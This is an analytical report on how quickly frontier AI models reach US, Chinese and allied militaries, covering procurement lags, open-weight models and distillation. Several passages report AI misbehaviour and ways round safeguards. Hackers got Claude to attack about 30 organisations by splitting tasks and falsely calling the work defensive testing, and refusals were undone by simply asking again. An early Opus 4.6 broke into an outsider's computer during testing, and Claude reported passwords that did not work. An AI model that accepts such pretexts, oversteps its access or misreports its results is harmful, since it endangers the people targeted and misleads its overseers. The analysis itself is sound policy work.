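Software such as a chatbot avoids some of the worst delays because it doesn't need manufacturing or flight tests. The warship example is the most relevant to frontier models. The captain already had access to the software and had a reason to want any advantage, but did not know how it would behave in battle, so faster approval would not have helped.

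Steckler expects a war with a major power to remove the political and bureaucratic barriers first. Ukraine now tests and approves uncrewed systems in as little as two weeks, down from one to two years. Shortages of parts and the need to retrain units would remain. He also argues that the Pentagon should modernise some barriers, such as testing, rather than remove them. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its main testing office by nearly 74% according to Steckler, or by roughly half according to Kane and Chaudhry.

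Marcuse and Steckler appear to disagree about how quickly the Pentagon adopts AI, in large part because they measure different things. Marcuse, who claims the Pentagon is ahead of most large companies, counts the people who can use a model. Steckler looks at whether units have changed how they work.

### Where integration has worked

A Pentagon task force worked with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division in a tent at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, to build an agent for one of the division's cyber tasks. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the task force, told a conference in November that the agent cut the task from 100 hours to 15, and that he had enlisted the cyber officers to spread it to other units. Hetrick was describing his own team's work, and he did not give an error rate. The method fits Steckler's account, since the soldiers who would use the agent helped to shape it. It is hard to repeat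 across a force of three million because each project needs engineers who can spend time with a unit, and Kane and Chaudhry list technical staff among the Pentagon's main shortages.

Maven is the larger case. Steckler reports that, according to an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, older image-recognition software had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. Kane and Chaudhry report that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

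Nobody outside the programme knows how many of those targets were correct. In the latest public test, in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The test came before the war and is weak evidence about the combined system, because Claude was not the software recognising objects.

Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) collects press reports that US forces used Claude in combat operations even earlier, in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. If they are right, this happened 14 months after Claude first reached secret networks. Claude may have been integrated into operations sooner without being reported, so 14 months is an upper limit for this case. Anthropic had released several newer models by then, and the Claude used in the raid was probably not the one that Palantir first installed.

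Replacing Claude took less time. By 10 September, about six months after the Pentagon ordered its staff to stop using Anthropic's products, Michael estimated that 90% of classified work had moved to other companies' models. Much of the integration work is connecting data, building interfaces and training users, and that work carries over to a new model. The long delay therefore comes mainly from building the platform. Once people rely on Maven, the Pentagon can put a newer model in it in months, and perhaps eventually in days.

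### Allied militaries

Less is known about other countries' armed forces. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, and France's defence ministry has an agreement with Mistral, a French AI company. There is no public date for when a particular frontier model reached a classified allied network under either deal. OpenAI has also listed cyber-defence partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but such partnerships can help protect civilian networks without giving an army access to a model. Allies that buy American models presumably also wait for their own security approvals, so most are probably no faster than the Pentagon, but there is too little evidence to estimate a lag.

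### How far "years behind" still holds

Frontier models no longer generally take years after public release to become available on military networks. GPT-4 took about 14 months to reach a classified cloud, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took less than five, and Gemini 3.5 Flash reached unclassified users on the day of its release. These are only a handful of cases, and companies and officials are more likely to advertise quick deliveries than slow ones, but the cases are hard to reconcile with a general lag of several years.

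Measured from first internal use, the delay also includes the time the lab has the model before releasing it. For a released model from a company already on the platform, a reasonable estimate is two to seven months for unclassified networks, assuming the Pentagon meets its 30-day target. Classified networks could take longer. No such estimate is possible for models that a lab does not release.

Frontier models still generally take years to go from first internal use to routine use across the armed forces. Most units had no general-purpose model on an official network before December 2025, and few of those that now have one have connected it to their own data and tools. The exceptions matter for the argument about loss of control, because the Pentagon integrated frontier models early in targeting, where mistakes can kill people. In Maven, the military can already use a model within months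 of its public release.

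## Do open-weight models remove the military's lag?

The Pentagon got closed models only when companies were willing to supply them. A military can instead download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to run. The download takes hours, but a lag remains because open models reach a given level of ability months after closed ones, and the military still has to get its copy working.

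### What a download provides

A military that downloads a model needs no contract or permission. The dispute with Anthropic kept Claude off GenAI.mil, but the developer of an open model has almost no way to enforce limits on military use. In July 2026, the UK's AISI described other benefits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* An organisation can run the model privately, adapt it to particular tasks and count on it staying the same, because the developer cannot change or discontinue a downloaded copy. Open models can also be cheap. At advertised prices, a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

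Suppliers of closed models now offer some of these benefits. Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military* reports that data from the Pentagon's ChatGPT stays in a government environment and that OpenAI does not train on it. Open weights therefore matter most to armed forces that the leading labs will not supply.

A military that uses open weights has to provide the chips and other things a supplier would have provided. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the strongest open model from a US company is Amazon's Ergo. It has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill most of the memory of a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. An army can install that server in a headquarters, but a soldier can't carry it. A model with 20 billion parameters needs only about 20 gigabytes of memory and can run on a good laptop. US officials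 were interested in models of that kind in May 2025, according to Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* (2025).

Engineers must then connect the model to military data, perhaps train it further on military documents, and find out how it fails. The computer that runs it also needs the same kind of security approval as any other military system.

### How far open models trail closed ones

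Epoch AI estimates that the best open models are four months behind the best closed ones. Its researchers combine many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, they resampled the benchmark results many times and counted the open model as level if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the samples, which is a lenient test. When they required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the gap grew to six months.

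Epoch AI gives two reasons why even this estimate may be too small. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, possibly because their developers optimise harder for the public tests. Labs also keep some of their best models unreleased.

AISI measured only cyber skills. It gave models 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also ran longer tests in simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far there as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Open models from January to September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

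AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results. It also regards the network tests as weaker evidence, because there were few of them and a model that stalled might have lacked either hacking skill or the ability to plan over many steps. The narrower gap is also no guide to whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. A later test by AISI and its US counterpart gave some reason to doubt that they will. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on exploits, according to The Decoder.

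Two measurements from the autumn help show how much the answer depends on the method. Barry and Jaeho Lee at Epoch AI compared cyber scores, and Barry reports the result for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka measured how long an open model came after the first public closed model with the same general score.

| Measurement | Open model | Distance behind closed models |
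|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, January to May 2026 | The best available each day | 4 months on average, 6 on the strict test |
| AISI, cyber, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on network attacks |
| Barry, cyber, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, general ability, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, general ability, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

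The gap also grows by a day for each day without a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later. The Pentagon is unlikely to trust a Chinese model with secret data, so Ergo's six-month figure is probably more relevant to US forces.

### A limit on the lag

These distances put a ceiling on how far a military has to fall behind. Let P be the procurement lag, from a closed model's public release until military staff can use it. Let O be the time until someone publishes an open model of equal ability, and S the time the military needs to set up that open model. The military can take the quicker route, so its lag L behind released models satisfies

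L ≤ min(P, O + S).

S applies only to the open route because P already includes the work of installing the closed model. The formula describes a military that uses both routes as well as it can, but a military that uses neither could be years behind.

Gemini 3.5 Flash is the fast case. It arrived on GenAI.mil the day it was released, so P was zero and an open model could not have arrived sooner. It scored 156.3 on Epoch AI's index, while Kimi K2.6, the best open model in the index that day, scored 151.6. P could even be negative. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) reports that a recent executive order creates a voluntary framework giving the federal government access to some frontier models up to 30 days before release. But the framework is meant for security, and access to check a model is not the same as using it for military work.

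ChatGPT is the slow case, with 203 days between its announcement and its arrival. Suppose a military waited that long for a newly released model. If an equally capable open model came out four months (122 days) after that release, the military would get it sooner only if set-up took less than 81 days. If the gap were six months, set-up would have to take less than about three weeks.

One company's experience suggests that 81 days is possible but tight. OpenAI published its open model gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, and by October the US company EdgeRunner AI had adapted it for military tasks. This was development work and did not include the approvals a military network requires. If those approvals take the 12 to 18 months that Kane and Chaudhry describe, open weights save time only where the military already has an approved system to run them on. Otherwise, S includes the same wait, and the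 open route is slower because its wait starts later.

Open weights make the greatest difference to an armed force that no frontier lab will sell to. They cut its lag from indefinite to O + S, perhaps six or seven months if it has chips and competent engineers.

The ceiling applies only to released models. If a lab uses a model for six weeks before releasing it, an open model matches it four months after release, and the military needs another month for set-up, the military gets that capability about six and a half months after the lab's staff. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared, it matched a closed model that was 64 days old, but Anthropic already had three unreleased models. No public index can measure how far Kimi was behind those.

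### Military uses so far

The best-known early case is ChatBIT, a chatbot for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions, which six Chinese researchers from three institutions described in June 2024. Two of the institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers built ChatBIT on Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, according to Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. Meta called the use unauthorised but had little power to stop it.

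The paper claimed that ChatBIT did better than some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but it did not explain how this was measured. ChatBIT's extra training used only 100,000 military dialogues. Joelle Pineau, a Meta vice president, called that "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (pieces of words) used to train large models. The comparison is a little unfair, since Meta had already done the expensive training and adapting a model takes far less data. But a small amount of extra training does not turn a weak model into a strong one. Llama 2 13B scores 105 on Epoch AI's index, and the original GPT-4 scores 126.

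ChatBIT was therefore far behind the closed frontier, and there is no evidence that the PLA put it into service. Its development shows that military researchers will use a downloaded model even when its licence forbids it. Pomfret and Pang also found a paper in which two researchers at a state aircraft maker used Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming an enemy's electronics from the air. Chinese forces have since turned to DeepSeek and other domestic models.

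Three days after the ChatBIT report, Meta announced that US defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. The US military showed "significant interest" in OpenAI's gpt-oss models in 2025, according to CSET's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025). Nvidia and Reflection, two of the companies in the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements for classified networks, also develop open-weight models.

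The best indication of what adaptation can achieve comes from EdgeRunner, which trained gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. The company claims in *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) that the resulting model matched or beat GPT-5 on nearly all of its tests of combat skills, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. EdgeRunner wrote those tests and sells such models, so the claim needs an independent check. Matching GPT-5 on military questions also does not mean matching it in general. Even gpt-oss-120b, the larger model in the same family, scores about nine points below GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index.

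EdgeRunner says in The Western Journal that it also has a research agreement with the Air Force Research Laboratory and a Space Force contract to develop AI agents. Neither shows that soldiers depend on an open model in operations. EdgeRunner's chief executive, Tyler Saltsman, argues that closed models are black boxes because outsiders cannot inspect their weights or training data. Open weights only partly solve this, because nobody can yet read a model's goals from its weights, and many developers of open models keep their training data private.

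### Copying a stronger model's answers

Distillation means training a cheaper model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. The student's developer needs only enough of the teacher's answers, not its weights. A military could benefit by downloading an open model that a company had distilled, or by distilling one itself.

Elbaum, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, thinks distillation probably accounts for much of China's progress. He argues that Chinese labs have too little computing power to discover frontier methods by trial and error, since China has about 15% of the world's high-end AI computing and the United States about three-quarters. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and others of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to send Claude millions of requests.

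This evidence suggests that distillation happens on a large scale but does not establish how much it contributes, which Elbaum concedes would be hard to measure. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and several Chinese labs deny relying on the practice. Elbaum's cost example also makes distillation look cheaper than it is. He cites a Stanford project that built a capable model for $600, when Llama had cost $82,000 to train. The Stanford team started from Llama and trained it further on answers from an OpenAI model, so the $600 covered only the last step.

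Recent restrictions might offer a better test. In October Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, and labs increasingly hide their models' reasoning, which could otherwise be used to train student models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. If the lag grows, the cause will be unclear, because the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time.

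For the bound, distillation mostly explains why O is short, since the measured gap already includes whatever open-model developers gained from it. A military laboratory that distilled a model in secret would not appear in these figures and might be a little quicker, but it would still have to wait until it could query the teacher model. It could not distill a model that a lab keeps internal unless someone inside leaked the model's outputs.

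### An older model that nobody can recall

An open model can be dangerous even when it is behind the frontier. GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks, and an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into an outsider's computer during Anthropic's tests in January. GLM-5.2 may not have the same faults, which depend on how each company trains its models, but a military can now download a model with enough skill to do what Opus 4.6 did. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

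Once a developer makes a model's weights public, it can never again monitor how people use the model, ban users or withdraw it. AISI notes that users can often remove a model's trained refusals easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, AISI got past the refusal by asking again a few times. OpenAI could quarantine its research model after the attack on Hugging Face, but Z.ai could do nothing comparable about copies of GLM-5.2 on a foreign army's computers.

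Open and closed models differ less on a classified network, where a closed model's developer cannot monitor its use from outside either. The developer's contract and staff determine what it can do there. OpenAI has promised that engineers with security clearances will help the government and that cleared safety researchers will stay involved. A military that downloads an open-weight model has to do this work itself. It can shut down its copy, but only if it notices a problem.

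Open release also has a safety advantage. Outside researchers can study the weights, and many people may have found a model's faults before a military adopts it. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But each military must learn of a fault and fix its own copy, and there is no list of who has copies. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models reportedly do not yet cover open ones.

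## Does military-civil fusion get frontier models to China's armed forces sooner?

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), can, like anyone else, download a Chinese company's open-weight model on the day of its release. Some people in Washington expect the PLA to get models before release because of military-civil fusion, China's state policy of sharing technology, firms and people between its civilian economy and its armed forces. If the policy gave the PLA a model as soon as the company's own staff had it, there would be almost no period when only the company could lose control of it.

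### What the policy consists of

The policy has its roots in 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and in 2017 took charge of a new commission to run it. Officials now use the term less often in public, but McFaul and colleagues think the goals are the same.

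The PLA advertises contracts on an online portal where private companies can bid. Some universities do both civilian and military research. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, for example, hosts a national research centre for drones and won 33 military AI contracts in 2023 and 2024. The Decoder reports that subsidies and tax breaks encourage civilian companies to adapt their products for military use.

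The state also has legal power over companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work, and a 2010 mobilisation law allows the state to requisition civilian property in a defence emergency. Beijing is not known to have used either law to take a model from an AI lab, although such an order would probably be secret.

The public record looks more like ordinary commerce than state direction. McFaul and colleagues studied 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. At least 3,789 organisations bid and 1,560 won. Companies have good reasons to bid without a state order, since military work can be more profitable than civilian sales and a public contract can lead to secret ones.

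Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, 243 were companies that declared no state ownership. State-owned firms won the largest contracts on average, at $747,340, compared with $170,048 for those companies. McFaul and colleagues cannot tell whether military-civil fusion caused the private firms' success, and they warn that many of these firms almost certainly have informal ties to the state.

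The PLA published about a fifth more AI awards between May and December 2024 than in the same months of 2023. An earlier CSET study found 343 AI equipment contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020, but it used a different sample, so comparing the totals would not give a reliable growth rate.

### Signs of a short lag

In June 2025 an anonymous US State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services, and that procurement records of the PLA and its suppliers mentioned the company more than 150 times. In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China argued that Chinese developers whose models US companies use are increasingly answerable to Beijing.

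The timing of DeepSeek's first military uses suggests a short lag. The company released its R1 reasoning model on 20 January 2025. TechCentral's *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025) reports that in February the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle "powered by DeepSeek" that can carry out combat-support operations autonomously at 50 km/h. In March, the *South China Morning Post* reported that a PLA hospital had approved the use of R1 to suggest treatment plans to doctors. By May, a senior aircraft designer who had worked on China's J-15 and J-35 fighters said his team was using DeepSeek.

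PLA units also began to ask for DeepSeek by name. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber range, a network for practising attacks and defence, that could connect to DeepSeek for "intelligent attack". McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* also describes an August request for a DeepSeek system that would translate, write documents and analyse flight paths. Another unit wanted to use DeepSeek to control groups of uncrewed vehicles.

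Estimates of how often this happens vary. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), written for the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, found dozens of notices asking for DeepSeek tools in six months. Reuters found about a dozen tenders in 2025, according to Taiwan News, and DroneXL (2025) reports that only one mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's rival model. The State Department official's much larger figure also covered defence companies.

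The PLA's portal publishes around 25,000 notices a day. Over six months, even 100 notices about DeepSeek would be about one in 45,000, although most of the others presumably have nothing to do with software. These counts exclude secret purchases.

The PLA's interest in commercial models predates R1. In October 2024 it sought to run GLM, a family of models from Beijing's Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), on a military office network. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) cites the House committees' report for this. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil to its office staff 14 months later, but that gap doesn't show that the PLA had access first. October 2024 is when the PLA requested a service, and some US military staff had already tried GPT-4 in 2023.

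### What fusion adds to a free download

Most Chinese labs publish their models' weights (Luong 2026, *Two Loops*), and DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM all include open-weight models. The PLA could have installed these without military-civil fusion, so the notices don't show that the policy got it models any sooner. The policy would clearly shorten the lag only if the PLA got models before their release or had help from the labs' engineers.

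The strongest evidence of such help concerns Zhipu. The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company, but they did not report what the visitors discussed. The visitors could have gone there to get an unreleased model, buy an ordinary product or check the company's security.

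Most contracts in the public record go to companies that build systems around models. Cheung and Lau found that private firms had won most of the PLA's DeepSeek contracts, perhaps because state-owned firms are more cautious. One of the largest went to 100 Trust, a Shanxi hardware company with clearance for secret projects. The PLA later barred 100 Trust from bidding for a year because it had submitted falsified documents.

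Military-civil fusion might matter more if Chinese labs stopped publishing their best models. The House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to those models. The PLA would then need the developer's cooperation, as the Pentagon does with closed US models, and Beijing's power over companies would make the developer less likely to refuse.

### Obstacles inside the PLA

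Chinese military researchers have doubts about AI. A 2024 CSET review of dozens of Chinese journal articles on AI and warfare found that defence experts worried about poor military data, weak testing standards and whether commanders could trust AI systems. Cheung and Lau describe similar complaints about DeepSeek from researchers at defence institutes, who reported that its response times fluctuated, that results were hard to reproduce when networks were under strain, and that tests used samples too small to support firm conclusions. Others feared data leaks and tampering through the open-source code around the models.

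Researchers at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy thought DeepSeek's R1 was too big for small autonomous vehicles. They preferred DeepSeek's V3, but found that it sometimes gave dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. DeepSeek published both models at the same size, 671 billion parameters, so the researchers may have meant one of the smaller versions. Another Chinese paper claims that DeepSeek can run on drones because it is an eighth the size of GPT-4, although OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. Published PLA research is therefore a poor guide to what works in the field.

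Secrecy causes further delay. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, Reuters, 2026) reported that Chinese researchers had distilled OpenAI and Anthropic models. Reuters had reviewed more than 80 papers and patents, according to NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*. In a 2025 paper, researchers from a PLA intelligence and cyber unit said that outside models were unsuitable for classified information. They instead used GPT-3.5 to summarise software code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries, so that the Chinese model could run entirely on military networks. GPT-3.5 was more than two years old by the time of the paper.

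The PLA may also have too few capable officers. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) report in *China's Military AI Wish List* that the PLA sees AI decision tools as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. That gives it a strong reason to adopt them, but the same officers would have to notice when the tools were wrong.

### Chips and reluctant companies

UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* reports that a US congressional commission still sees a significant gap in computing power, mainly because of American export controls. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips to run a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek and a smaller Qwen model. The 70-billion-parameter version of R1 that DeepSeek published was Meta's Llama, retrained on R1's answers. The 16 chips have enough memory to hold the full R1 at one byte per parameter,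 so the laboratory chose a weaker model than they could have run.

Other PLA requests specify domestic technology. According to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, Reuters found that PLA affiliates sought and used Huawei chips, though Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen. In the same review, Reuters found 35 patent filings that mention Nvidia's restricted A100 chips, The Decoder reports. Neither finding shows how many chips the PLA has.

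Companies also have reasons to avoid the PLA. A US company needs a licence to sell technology to firms on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which includes Zhipu and the speech-recognition company iFlytek. In 2021 iFlytek reportedly sold its stake in its subsidiary iFlytek Digital to a group that iFlytek's own executives controlled. iFlytek Digital later won 20 contracts, the most of any company without declared state ownership in CSET's data.

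In 2022 the robot maker Unitree joined several Western companies in pledging not to weaponise its general-purpose robots, yet McFaul and Bresnick found PLA requests for its robotic dogs. A company that objects to military use cannot easily stop a contractor from buying its products or downloading its models, but it can withhold its engineers and unreleased models unless the state compels it to provide them.

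### From a tender to a working system

Tenders show only what the PLA wants to buy. Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 AI-related PLA tenders from 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. None was for a major weapons system. The documents are no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check the findings, and the sample ends just before DeepSeek released R1.

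Going by those deadlines, the cyber range would have been ready roughly between July and November 2025, assuming the Anhui unit took a month or two to choose a supplier and the supplier took three to six months to deliver. That is six to ten months after R1's release. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached secret US networks sooner after its release, and GPT-4 took longer to reach a top-secret cloud. Nobody outside China has confirmed that the supplier delivered the range.

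China's record has gaps at most of the dates needed for a comparison with the United States.

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| First internal use | GPT-4: about six months before release. Mythos Preview: six weeks before its announcement | No reliable public date for any leading model |
| Public release | Known for released models | Known for released models |
| Military availability | Gemini 3.5 Flash: same day, unclassified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet: under five months, secret networks | R1: about two months, at one hospital. No start date for any classified network |
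| Integration into operations | Claude in Maven, with reported combat use by January 2026 | Requests, pilots and a vehicle on display, but no confirmed use in an operation |

Chinese labs have little reason to fill the first gap, because China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public and do not require a company to report a model that only its staff use. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged that the PLA had probably bought generative AI for intelligence work, but that does not give a date either. The House committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek, but the PLA publishes so little that this is weak evidence that none took place.

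There is also no sign that the Chinese government has a more capable model. McFaul and Bresnick believe that commercial labs build China's best models, so civilians probably lead there too.

### Earlier access to a weaker model

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the US frontier by seven months on average since 2023. By Raschka's count, the gap in general ability has since narrowed to 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Barry estimates that the gap in cyber skills is about twice that.

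The House Homeland Security Committee argues that a six-month lead is no longer a safe assumption in cybersecurity. It cites a September report from a US developer that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. That gap is close to six months, and it was between six and seven months if counted from February, when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. The committee's stronger point is that anyone can now download a model with a capability that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release.

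Suppose Chinese labs trail the US public frontier by G, and the PLA needs a further time C to put a new Chinese model to use. It then trails that frontier by G + C. If the Pentagon takes U to get a new US model, the PLA has the better model only when

G + C < U.

With G at 93 days and the Pentagon meeting its 30-day target, the PLA would be behind even if it could use Chinese models on the day of release. If the Pentagon took 203 days, as it did with ChatGPT, the PLA would be ahead if it could start using Chinese models less than 110 days after release. The six to ten months estimated for the cyber range is well over that limit.

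This comparison covers only released models. Chinese labs may have unreleased ones too, so the gap between the two countries' best internal models is unknown.

If a model must be very advanced before its operators can lose control of it, a US lab will probably build such a model before any Chinese organisation does. Immediate PLA access to Chinese models would not change that, but Chinese labs would lose the time they have to find faults before military use. A weaker model is less able to evade its operators but may make more mistakes. The artillery academy's complaint about aggressive targeting shows how such mistakes could kill people without any loss of control.

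### The American equivalent

The United States increasingly connects its AI companies with its armed forces in a similar way, mainly through contracts. CSET took its term for China's new military suppliers, "nontraditional vendors", from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, which wanted the department to buy more from such companies. The Pentagon's four AI agreements of mid-2025 were worth up to $800 million in total. The PLA's public AI awards in CSET's data totaled $535.5 million over two years, but about a quarter of the notices gave no value and the data leaves out secret contracts.

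US contracts have also secured closed models on release day and, from OpenAI, engineers with security clearances. The public record does not show the PLA getting either. US companies also have more room to refuse. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business in their dispute, but it kept its models and its other customers. No leading Chinese lab is known to have publicly refused the PLA, perhaps because refusing would be riskier, or because the PLA can use open models without asking.

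## Could some dangerous capabilities appear first inside a military or intelligence agency?

There is no public evidence that any armed force or intelligence agency has a better general-purpose model than the labs. But what a model can do in practice depends on its data, tools and permissions as well as its weights, so the same model can be more dangerous in an agency than in the lab that trained it. A military could therefore be first to have a particular dangerous capability, even with a model it got from a company.

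### What an agency adds to a model

An agency can train a model further on secret records, such as intercepted messages or notes on unpublished software flaws. It can connect the model to tools that companies lack, such as a stock of working cyberattacks or live video from surveillance aircraft. It can obtain a version that does not refuse military requests. Some of its staff may also have legal authority to act against real targets. An OpenAI employee who told an agent to break into a foreign ministry would probably be committing a crime, while the same order could be routine at the NSA.

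*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the defence contractor Booz Allen, argues that assessments should cover the whole system: the model, the software around it, its tools and its freedom to act. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government and gains from alarm about cyberattacks, but a 2025 case supports its point. In November of that year, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, with the model doing most of the work. Any customer could buy access to the same model. The hackers added software that split the attack into small tasks, falsely told Claude it was doing defensive testing, and directed it at real targets. Claude still made mistakes, and sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work.

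### Cyber skills in public tests

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI has since built harder tests. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive research and protects its network with encrypted internal traffic and software that blocks suspicious programs. The test's designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved the test in every completed run.

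The figures below for The Last Ones come from a summary in AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The times and costs for Zero Energy come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The last two rows come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers attacks on real software and hardware.

| Test | Model | Result |
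|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 22 of 32 steps on average; finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Solved every completed run; median 42.6 hours and $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved every completed run; median 15.4 hours and $168 |
| Irregular's hard challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | 17% |
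| Irregular's hard challenges | GPT-6 Astra | 39% |

Zero Energy was easier than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems without breaking into the outer ones first, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' main defences against password theft because it clashed with the simulation. Nobody was defending the network. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. He added, though, that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. In Irregular's tests, neither OpenAI model solved any challenge in the hardest category, "Elite".

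In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. The rating means that Astra can discover new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them largely on its own if it has "the right tools and access", which an intelligence agency is unusually well placed to provide.

These results are strong evidence that civilian labs were first to build general-purpose models with high cyber skills. They cannot rule out a secret equivalent, but to build one, an agency would have needed its own frontier model or a greatly improved version of a company's model.

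### The NSA and Mythos Preview

On 19 April 2026, Axios reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute with the company over permitted uses. The report appeared 54 days after Anthropic's staff began using the model and 12 days after the company announced it.

The 54-day gap is an upper limit, because the NSA must have started using the model before journalists heard of it. One source said the agency was among the roughly 40 organisations Anthropic had given access. If the NSA got the model on the day of the announcement, it did so 42 days after Anthropic's staff. By comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached secret networks almost five months after its public release.

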